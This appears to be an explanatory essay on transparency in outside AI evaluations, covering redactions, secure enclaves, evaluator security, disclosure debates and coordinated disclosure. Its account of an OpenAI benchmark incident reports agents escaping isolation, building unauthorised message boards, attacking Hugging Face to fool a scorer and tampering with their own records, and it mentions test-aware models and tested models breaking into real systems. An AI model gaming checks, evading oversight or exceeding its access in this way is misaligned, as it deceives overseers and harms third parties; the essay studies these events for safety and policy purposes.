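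Hiding attack details and test questions mostly protects the public, while hiding training methods, release plans and legal problems mostly protects the company. A single redaction can do both. A description of a safeguard could help an attacker and may also be valuable to a competitor, because a company with better safeguards can sell its model for more uses. Similarly, a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are an expensive asset that malicious people could misuse.

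METR read the five passages that Anthropic redacted from its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the stated reasons for two of them inaccurate or incomplete. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to "intellectual property protection". According to METR, one of these four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons". METR would have written "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the redaction also helped to protect Anthropic's own operations.

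None of this was scandalous. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm and the public would have learned little more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redactions of November 2026 removed much more important evidence. But readers are likely to accept a redaction more readily if the stated reason is public safety, and the company chooses which reason to state. It is therefore worth having an outsider check the stated reasons, even when the redactions are small.

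### The mutual privacy problem

Developers want to hide their models from evaluators, who in turn want to hide their tests from developers. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as a problem of "mutual privacy", in which each side wants to hide some information that the other needs.

An evaluator might need, for example, a version of the model without safeguards. The developer has no good reason to read the test questions, but it may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The simplest way to get this assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which also lets the developer see the questions.

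At present, the developer's interests usually prevail. Most evaluators send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and not on their fully private set. Because testing is voluntary, evaluators have little power to demand better terms.

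Letting developers see more of the evaluators' methods could make tests more effective. After METR's predecessor tested one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. The evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence. That lost time seems acceptable when a test is meant to check the developer's claims, but perhaps not when the aim is simply to find as many faults as possible.

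### Encryption and secure hardware

One solution is a trusted intermediary who sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, review the main technical alternatives that researchers have proposed. *Homomorphic encryption* would let an evaluator run calculations on a model that stays encrypted, but it is far from ready for modern language models. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove that its model had passed a test without revealing the model. It is unclear whether this can work for the largest models, and Bucknall and colleagues note that existing versions let the developer see the whole test.

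Tlaie and Farrell considered *secure enclaves* the most promising option. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried one with the British government's AI institute and Anthropic. The test used only GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset, and it did not hide the model's architecture from the evaluators.

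By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had used an enclave to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against private questions. To run such a test, one side rents an enclave. Its chip then produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides check against the software they agreed on. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. Once both sides approve, the test runs and the enclave releases the results to whichever side they agreed should receive them.

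The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

This is real progress, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the fingerprint. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Using a different cloud provider would make the guarantee more convincing, if Google were willing to put its model there.

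The pilot also used a small model on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say the extra computation is no longer the main obstacle, since the protection adds less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review take more effort. Approving code in advance works better for a fixed list of questions than for red teaming, in which testers keep changing their approach.

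*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, while revealing only the results. Such chips would help outsiders follow a model's development without seeing how the developer built it.

These methods could also leave companies with less to redact, because evaluators would see less confidential information. They would help less with work such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the evaluator has to read and judge confidential arguments.

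### How evaluators guard secrets

Evaluators still handle many secrets directly. METR labels every document and chat channel with one of six confidentiality levels, so that staff can see who may read it. Staff use codenames for developers as well as models, and will say "playful-panda lab" even when everyone present knows which company it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also logs mistakes and near misses, and warns staff about small leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a room.

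The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 tested these defences. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material put an AI-written application on a personal cloud computer. A fault in the application silently turned off its login check. An attacker stole a key to publicly available models and, over three weeks, used credits worth about $600,000. The theft was easy to miss because the models' developer had given METR the credits free, so there was no bill, and METR was used to running very large tests.

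The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. They were apparently after money, and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could have given outsiders access to a database of unpublished test data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the fault and reported it. The attackers had tried the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or seen any private data.

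METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and paid outside specialists to attack its systems. Its levels and codenames were sensible, but they could not protect data that someone had put in the wrong place.

Hurel and colleagues have tried to turn such precautions into a common framework. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google. The framework has seven categories of risk:

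- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The framework rates these risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. Letting someone change a model's internal workings is the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Asking the model questions is among the least dangerous, though someone who asks enough of them could train a copy on the answers.

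The framework then matches each risk with precautions and assigns responsibility for them. Developers should provide most of the technical protection, such as secure enclaves and logins that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the rest, including staff screening, rules on deleting data and prompt reports of any breach. The framework also calls for a check on an evaluator's security before it gets access. The check is reasonable, but a small university group would find it much harder to pass than METR would.

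The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their framework is more useful for deciding which precautions a particular test needs than for estimating how likely a leak is.

### Are outsiders a leak risk?

The known cases give only limited support to the idea that outside evaluators leak secrets. The closest example that Hurel and colleagues collected is Meta's LLaMA. In 2023 Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers, and it soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had handed over the weights without adequate protection, which is very different from letting someone test a model on the company's own computers. The other cases include a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and a contractor that left a list of websites in an open folder. None involves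 an evaluator revealing secrets about a closed frontier model, but companies and evaluators don't always report leaks, so there may have been others.

METR is not the only outsider to have made mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, reported in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access. No secrets leaked, but the incidents show that an evaluator's poor security can harm people uninvolved in the test.

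It is also unclear how well evaluators would withstand an attack by a determined government. Tlaie and Farrell rank attackers from hobbyists to well-funded state programmes, which may exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. METR's attackers in May seem to have been ordinary criminals, so its escape is weak evidence of how it would fare against a state.

These risks justify precautions more than they justify keeping evaluators out. A company can limit what evaluators may copy, end their access on a fixed date or require them to work on its premises. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the most secure option, and METR's staff already work this way at Anthropic. A company that still refuses all deep access on security grounds should be able to explain why these measures are not enough.

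The risk of a leak is an even weaker reason for letting a company veto publication. Leaks happen through theft or carelessness, which a veto doesn't prevent. When an evaluator sends the company a draft and takes out the details they agree to remove, that deals with the security problem in the report itself, so the company needs a different reason to block it.

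## Why tell the public what a model can do?

A company could give up its veto, fix every problem an outsider finds, and still prefer to share the findings only with its own safety staff and perhaps a government institute. Anyone who argues for telling the public has to show that other people can do something useful with the findings, and that this benefit outweighs the harm of also informing rivals and criminals.

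Two people with ties to METR have made much of the case for telling the public what models can do. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center when METR was still its evaluations team, and the team asked him to explain his position. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argues that publishing what models can and cannot do makes AI safer, even if it also attracts investment. He was referring to test questions and results, descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and small design details that are hard to separate from the results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, asks evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Both were giving personal views, but neither is disinterested, since publishing evaluations is a large part of METR's work.

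### Time to prepare

Christiano thinks most of the danger over the next few years comes from people being taken by surprise. Passing a law or securing a data centre takes months or years. People take precautions against what they believe a model can do, so if they underestimate it, they will start too late.

This applies to developers as well as governments. A company bases a model's security on how much harm it thinks a thief could do with it, so a low estimate leads to weak security. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested, which suggests that this concern is realistic. Christiano also expects evidence of dangerous capabilities to drive government policy, unless something like an AI system taking over a data centre happens first. He guesses that a realistic improvement in public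 understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", though he says the effect is hard to quantify.

People can't learn all this by using the products, because companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, told 80,000 Hours in a 2023 podcast interview that OpenAI had already finished GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. He considered this a thoughtful way to let people get used to the technology. But anyone who judged the state of AI by trying ChatGPT that month was judging it by the older model.

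The Hugging Face break-in suggests how earlier disclosure might help. In interviews for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. If OpenAI had published this in June, other companies could have looked for the same behaviour in their own agents. However, it isn't clear when anyone at OpenAI understood how much the behaviour mattered, so the company may not have known enough to warn others by then. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' breach until about a week after it happened.

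### Who can use the evidence

Private disclosure may not be enough, since it relies on people inside companies and government institutes to interpret the evidence correctly. Cotra doubts they reliably can, because the science is so young. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra also finds most of the companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove.

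Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less effort verifying these claims and more on producing evidence, and to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, a norm she calls "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could use the evidence to form their own judgements on difficult scientific questions. She argues that outside scientists would also weigh safety against speed differently from company employees, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less from going faster.

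This argument works only if the published evidence is detailed enough for a scientist to dispute the evaluator's conclusion. If a report gives only a score and a reassuring sentence, outsiders learn what the evaluator thinks but have little basis for judging whether it is right.

Competitors are another audience. Cotra says companies find it very difficult, socially and legally, to share detailed information with each other in private, and that private programmes for sharing evidence have been tried and have proved very difficult too. Companies mostly learn from one another's public papers, system cards and risk reports. She often talks to company researchers who read these documents to find out how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, but find too little detail to copy the methods. Better documents would help the industry agree on shared standards, which she thinks it will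 need to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

A company that publishes puts itself at a disadvantage by revealing its methods, while its competitors get much of the benefit. Companies are therefore likely to publish less than would be good for everyone, which seems to be what Cotra's contacts have found.

Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If METR spent a month inside a company and published only a one-line verdict, readers could not tell whether the investigation was thorough, careless or too friendly to the company. When evaluators have to publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can spot weak evaluations, and a company gains less from choosing a lenient evaluator. This matters because evaluators depend heavily on the companies' goodwill.

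Voters and legislators would live with the consequences of a serious failure, and they cannot decide whether to regulate a technology if only its makers know what it can do. A confidential briefing would help the officials who received it, but voters couldn't judge whether those officials had responded sensibly. Governments may also need to seek out evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* notes that experts make very different predictions about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, for which the evidence is still partial, and suggests that policymakers treat this disagreement as a reason to collect evidence faster.

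In its 2025 advice to the American government, METR recommended making companies report training runs and deployments above a certain size, and measuring how far the leading developers had automated their own research. Such reports could go to officials alone, but public findings have already entered the political debate. A campaign newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, used METR's Frontier Risk Report to urge Congress to require outside evaluation. On 30 September 2026, five weeks after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident, according to METR's list of publications.

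In a June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, METR set out its views on which information outsiders need. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies publish reports on their models' risks and redact them under a policy they also publish. Companies would mainly remove trade secrets with little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information. They would clearly mark any redaction that hid something readers needed to understand the danger.

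### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Cotra helped carry out an investigation that tried to follow her advice. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and some of these then attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, The Decoder reported, METR called on AI companies to submit their most serious incidents to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. On 29 July METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of the ExploitGym incident.

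Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's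 own systems.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and unedited reasoning of a single agent. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data might be incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

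The results changed the public account of the attack. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The transcripts also suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but the agents could already produce answers and believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly.

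That explanation is more worrying, because it means hundreds of agents were working on how to conceal cheating. It also requires a different remedy, since a company that thought the agents were trying to get the answers might just store the answers more securely.

Readers could check a fair amount of this because the report included extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages, showed hourly activity on the board, and explained how the investigators had sorted the messages. The report also gives the weaknesses of particular figures. For example, it says that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, but that looser criteria had produced estimates of about 50%.

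Readers could also compare accounts. Hugging Face had published its own on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. It said that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. OpenAI's report also linked the cheating to tasks that may have been impossible. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. METR reached a similar conclusion, but OpenAI drew on METR's work, so the two findings aren't fully independent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

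According to Forlini, OpenAI's 37-page document left out the agents' prompt, all code, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The outside investigators' 91-page report contained many such messages. The investigators gave the public more of the evidence than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI could redact any non-public information in their report.

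OpenAI used that right. The investigators quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and part of the name that one agent chose for itself. In each case it cited intellectual property. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

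Some of the gaps had causes other than redaction. The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. These helpers made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators caught one helper failing to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious, but they expected that they had missed other errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

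Critics called the investigation too small and too narrow, and some thought a report should not be called independent if the company could edit it. Both complaints are fair, but the critics would have had much less evidence for them without the published terms and limitations.

Cotra says that someone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems right for the evidence in the report, but the investigators chose that evidence, with a lot of help from an unreliable model, out of an enormous collection of transcripts that outsiders cannot search. A sceptical scientist can therefore dispute what a quoted passage means but cannot look for passages that support a different conclusion. The investigators described their methods, but did not publish their code or the prompts they gave their helpers.

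### Does news of a capability speed up the race?

The main argument against this disclosure is that news can do harm even without technical detail. If a company leaves the method out of a report, competitors still learn that something works, which is valuable to them. Suppose a research director is deciding whether to spend $100 million on an idea and worries most that it will fail. A credible report that another laboratory has succeeded removes much of that worry, and the director can put good people on the problem knowing that it has a solution.

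Investors and governments also read what is published for the public. In 2023 Labenz summarised the fear that any demonstration makes others "pile on", first the big technology companies and then the big countries, so it would be better to keep quiet. Every new entrant leaves the others with less time for safety. A published test also gives developers a target. METR's chart tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. The campaign newsletter calls it the most closely watched metric in AI, and developers may well want to be at the top of it. If this is right, the most careful and credible evaluators do the most to speed up the race, whatever they intend, and nobody can make their results secret again.

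Christiano accepts that correcting an underestimate of what models can do may lead people to invest more, and that better tests may help researchers make faster progress. He still guesses that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harms, and calls this "a wild guess".

Part of his answer is that a published evaluation mostly informs people who don't work with language models every day, since those who do already have a good sense of what the models can do. The people pushing hardest for progress already spend so heavily that a little more enthusiasm adds less than it once would have. Governments, by contrast, respond to clear evidence and agreement among experts.

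He also argues that progress now partly replaces later progress, because developers who make the easy improvements today will have fewer left to make when models are more dangerous. For work on AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would win back about half a day later, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day. A later day is worth more because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. If each day of acceleration wins back *r* later days, each worth *v* days now, the net effect is *rv* − 1 days. With his guesses of *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. If *r* is only 0.2 and *v* is still 2, the world loses the equivalent of 0.6 of a day. If *v* is 4, which he might accept for government policy, the world gains a full day even at *r* = 0.5.

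The answer therefore depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. Christiano notes that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day just brings the future a day closer. It is above zero only where people have invested too little, which he thought in 2023 might be true of agents. That is much harder to believe now that a single OpenAI evaluation can launch tens of thousands of agents. This part of his argument has probably weakened, and with it his estimate of how little harm acceleration does.

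Labenz replied instead that the supply of chips and data was growing for reasons unrelated to any announcement, and that the design behind modern language models is so simple that others would soon find something as good. If a company kept quiet, he said, the ability would still be within reach, and the world might learn of it through a sudden jump in what models could do. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that AI research had been growing explosively before GPT-4, so specialists hardly needed to see the model to know that something important was happening, although lawmakers did.

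The two were discussing whether OpenAI should have released GPT-4, which is a much bigger step than publishing test results. A release gives competitors a working product to study and shows that customers will pay for it. If the release did little to speed up the specialists, a report should do even less, but it may also do less to alert the lawmakers, who had been able to try ChatGPT for themselves.

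One reply to Christiano was that work on agents today would teach developers how to build better ones, so faster progress now could also speed up later progress. A more general worry is that nobody may have a workable plan for what to do once a test reveals a dangerous capability, in which case the tests might only give people a false sense of security. This is a serious objection to relying on evaluations at all, published or not, but keeping the results secret would hardly make a plan more likely.

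The sharpest disagreement was over Christiano's claim that better agents might make AI safer because they would work in steps that people could read and judge. The case for sharing does not strictly depend on this claim. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before any serious "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Critics agreed with him about publishing test results but expected developers to train agents by rewarding success on long, complicated tasks, which would make the agents harder to understand and control.

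### The evidence since 2023

The critics were closer to the truth about reward hacking. Forlini describes the Hugging Face attack as an extreme case of it, and OpenAI wrote in its report that fighting the problem takes constant effort. Christiano has done better on legibility. The investigators could work out the agents' motives because the agents had reasoned in words that people could mostly follow, although they had produced far too much text for people to read.

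It is harder to say whether news of capabilities has sped up the race. AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, while evaluators have published more and more results. That fits the critics' view, but it also fits Labenz's view that progress would continue with or without announcements.

The aftermath of the July incidents is some evidence that alarming news can slow companies down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now favour slowing AI development soon. But both companies knew about their own incidents and might have slowed down without any publicity.

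METR's report on the break-in also contained information that a competitor could use. METR found that the agents had together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, which might encourage a rival to invest in large teams of agents. The report probably had little additional effect, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the attack in July and OpenAI had described the agents' message board before METR published.

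The same reasoning applies to most evaluations of a model that is already on sale or soon will be. Competitors can test the product themselves, so a report tells them little that they couldn't find out in a week. The objection is much stronger when an evaluator discovers an unexpected ability in a model that only its developer has. Publishing the discovery could start a race well before one would otherwise have begun, even if the report left out the method. But unexpected abilities are also the ones that governments and other companies would most need time to prepare for.

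## Which parts of a dangerous finding can be published?

A tester who finds a dangerous capability can publish the finding in steps, each useful to different people. Suppose a new model can break into a common kind of office network without human help. The table lists what the tester could publish, from least to most revealing.

| What the tester publishes | Who can use it | What attackers gain |
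|---|---|---|
| **That the capability exists**: the model can break into these networks | Network owners can bring forward their security work, and officials can start asking questions | They learn that it is worth trying |
| **How strong it is**: it succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, at about $400 each | Owners, insurers and legislators can judge how urgent the problem is | They can compare the cost with that of other ways in |
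| **How the tester measured it**: the networks, tools and budget, and whether safeguards were on | Scientists can judge whether the figure is sound | They get hints about a setup that works |
| **Example outputs**: extracts from what the model wrote and did | Scientists can dispute the tester's interpretation | They may be able to use some extracts directly |
| **The method**: the full prompts, tools and sequence of actions | Developers can reproduce the problem and check a fix | They can do it themselves |

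Fewer people need each successive step, and each could do more harm than the last. A hospital deciding whether to spend money on its network this year needs only the first two. Scientists need the next two to form their own judgement, as Cotra wants. The method is needed mostly by the developers who have to fix the problem, and the tester can send it to them privately.

Withholding a method is difficult when it is the best evidence for the finding, as it sometimes is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe both in detail. *some notes about anthropics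 new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check because an expert must still confirm that even a computer-verified proof proves the right thing.

A company can sometimes prove that it has a practical cryptographic attack without revealing the method, by letting a sceptic choose a key, breaking it, and sending back only the answer. It is much harder to prove in a similar way that a model gives good advice about biological weapons.

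### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If they publish a flaw immediately, criminals can use it before the software's maker has a fix, but a maker who is told privately may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees to an embargo, a period of secrecy while the maker prepares a fix. The maker then releases the fix with a public warning, and the researcher may publish.

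*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes embargoes of a few months as the traditional norm. During an embargo, researchers could still tell other affected parties in private. Since 1988, CERT/CC, an American centre, has taken reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published warnings afterwards, so that no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

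A calculation with invented numbers shows why a short embargo makes sense. Suppose a flaw takes four weeks to fix. Each week, attackers have a 2% chance of finding it if nobody says anything, 5% if the researcher publishes only that it exists, and 60% if the researcher publishes the method. If the weekly chance is *p*, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, or 7.8% with silence, 18.5% with an announcement and 97.4% with the method.

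Publishing the method early would be reckless, and even announcing the finding more than doubles the risk. After four weeks, the researcher can publish everything with little added risk, provided people install the fix.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's developers saw the first signs of a serious fault in 2024. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, every possible fix had drawbacks, and work on it stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day.

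The fix then took about ten weeks and meant telling many people in advance. PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations package for their users, so those organisations needed the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, adds that firewall companies such as Cloudflare also had time to prepare protective rules.

The details became public in roughly the order of the table above. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, someone posted on the forum Hacker News that PHP had two flaws of the highest severity, affecting versions as far back as PHP 5. The poster later said this was an accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Defenders could use this information too. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled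 Security Patch*, reports that European and British authorities told organisations to prepare to install the fix, and the European team suggested isolating exposed systems if they couldn't install it immediately. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day.

Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation examined several supposed attacks that evening and found that none worked.

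The last and most revealing leak came from Chainguard, a software company that had received the fix early and released it to its customers more than six hours before everyone else got it. Attackers can study a fix to work out what was wrong, and AI has made this much faster. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unconvincing.

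Attackers had already made their first attempts on 17 October, three days before the forum post, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). But Chainguard's release protected only its own customers and left everyone else more exposed.

The results were better than many people had feared. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) counted about 209,000 attempted attacks in the week after the release. Only two succeeded, both against servers that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. Those servers are a small sample of the internet, however, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the American government. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that the embargo largely held and prevented a wave of break-ins, but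 also that the flaws were hard to exploit and everyone was lucky.

The forum post alone seems to have done little harm, which fits the small increase from 2% to 5% in the example, but this is weak evidence because the fix followed within a day. Two teams reported the same fault on the same day, and attackers apparently needed no leak to get started. These facts are more worrying for anyone relying on secrecy. When many people have similar AI tools, the chance of discovery may be well above 2% a week even if nobody talks.

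### When there is no fix

Coordinated disclosure works because publishing does little harm after a certain date. There can be such a date for a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, because the developer can usually strengthen the safeguards. This is in one respect easier than fixing PHP, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can protect all its customers at once, whereas Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never get the fix.

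A dangerous capability is harder to deal with. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers or withdraw it, but often cannot remove the ability without losing something useful. The skill that let AI tools find PHP's flaws for its defenders would also help attackers. Other companies may soon have models with the same ability, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

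If the example has no fix, the danger doesn't end in the fourth week. Attackers have a 65% chance of finding the capability within a year if the tester stays silent, and a 93% chance if the tester announces it. On average, they take 50 weeks if the tester stays silent, 20 after an announcement, and less than two if the tester publishes the method. Silence still delays attackers, but whether the delay helps depends on what people do with it.

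Suppose an announcement leads the likely victims to protect themselves within 10 weeks, while without one they would take a year to notice the problem and act. The chance that attackers discover the problem before the victims are protected is 40% with the announcement and 65% without it, so the tester should make the announcement, even though it makes discovery by attackers more likely in any given week. If the victims need 30 weeks after the announcement, the chance rises to 79%, and staying silent would be better. The two options are equally risky if the victims need about 20 weeks.

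These numbers are also invented, but a real tester would have to weigh how much an announcement helps attackers against how much sooner it lets defenders prepare. The answer may differ between cyberattacks and biology, because a company can sometimes protect itself from a cyberattack in days, while a new vaccine or a system for screening DNA orders takes much longer. The example also assumes that the weekly chance stays the same. If AI keeps improving, the chance will probably rise, and keeping the finding secret will gain less time than these figures suggest.

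The case against publishing the method is strong either way. If attackers have a 60% chance of obtaining it each week, they would almost certainly have it within a month, and few defenders could be ready by then.

### Anthropic's biological tests in 2023

Anthropic faced this choice early with *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023), which reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing whether its models could provide harmful biological information. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though not often in most of the areas tested, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic warned that the risk could become serious within two or three years if developers did nothing, and said that changing the training and filtering the models' answers had reduced harmful output.

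Anthropic therefore disclosed that the capability existed, roughly how strong it was, and a little about the testing, but no questions, answers or scores. This was enough for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn a Senate committee that summer, and it gave a would-be attacker very little. But a scientist who doubted the warning had nothing to examine. Anthropic could probably have published overall scores and some account of how the experts graded the answers without making an attack any easier.

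### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

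The companies did publish the remedy. They urged everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that the American standards agency NIST has approved and that the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

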